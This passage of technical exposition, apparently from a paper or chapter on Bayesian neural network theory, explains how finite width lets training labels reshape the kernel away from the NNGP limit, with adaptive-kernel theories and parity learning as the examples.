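To see how strong this effect is, consider one hidden unit with weights w, and let h be the list of its outputs at the training inputs, including the factor √2 from the kernel's normalisation. As before, c = (G + δI)⁻¹Y is the list of coefficients in kernel regression. Treat the contribution of the other units as fixed. To first order in 1/N, the labels and inputs multiply the prior probability of w by a factor proportional to

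exp( [(c·h)² − h·(G + δI)⁻¹h] / 2N ).

Only the term (c·h)² depends on the labels. It is large for units whose outputs line up with the part of the labels that the kernel fits poorly. If N goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed, the exponent goes to zero, so every hidden unit keeps its prior distribution and the kernel is the NNGP kernel whatever the labels are.

The labels still affect the prediction through c, but in a Gaussian process the variance of the prediction at a new input depends only on the inputs and the ridge. After 1,000 examples, the NNGP model therefore has the same predictive variance for the panel's parity as it would for a label that is always +1.

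At finite N the exponent is not zero, so units that overlap with the labels become more likely, and the kernel assigns more similarity to pairs of inputs with the same label. On a parity, this moves the kernel toward χ_S(x)χ_S(y), with which the label can be learned from a single example. Theories of finite-width Bayesian networks calculate this change by solving for the kernel and the prediction together. Helias and colleagues call such kernels adaptive.

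Papagiannouli and colleagues express the same idea as a penalty on each function. When the kernel is fixed, the penalty is half the function's squared norm. In their theory the kernel can vary, and moving it away from the NNGP kernel adds a penalty of its own. The function's penalty is then the smallest total over all kernels, which can be far below the fixed-kernel value.

A kernel that adapts to the labels helps with a parity only if it gains weight on the relevant switches in particular. In some simpler approximations, the labels change only the kernel's overall scale. This doesn't help with a parity, because the ratios between eigenvalues stay the same and, without a ridge, so do the predictions.

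A favourable posterior also doesn't mean that the parity can be learned with little computation. Mean-field Langevin dynamics is a noisy form of gradient descent that converges to a distribution over hidden units much like such a posterior. Kou and colleagues list a 2023 result by Suzuki and colleagues in which this method learns a parity of any fixed order from about d examples, but the network's width and the number of steps both grow exponentially with d.
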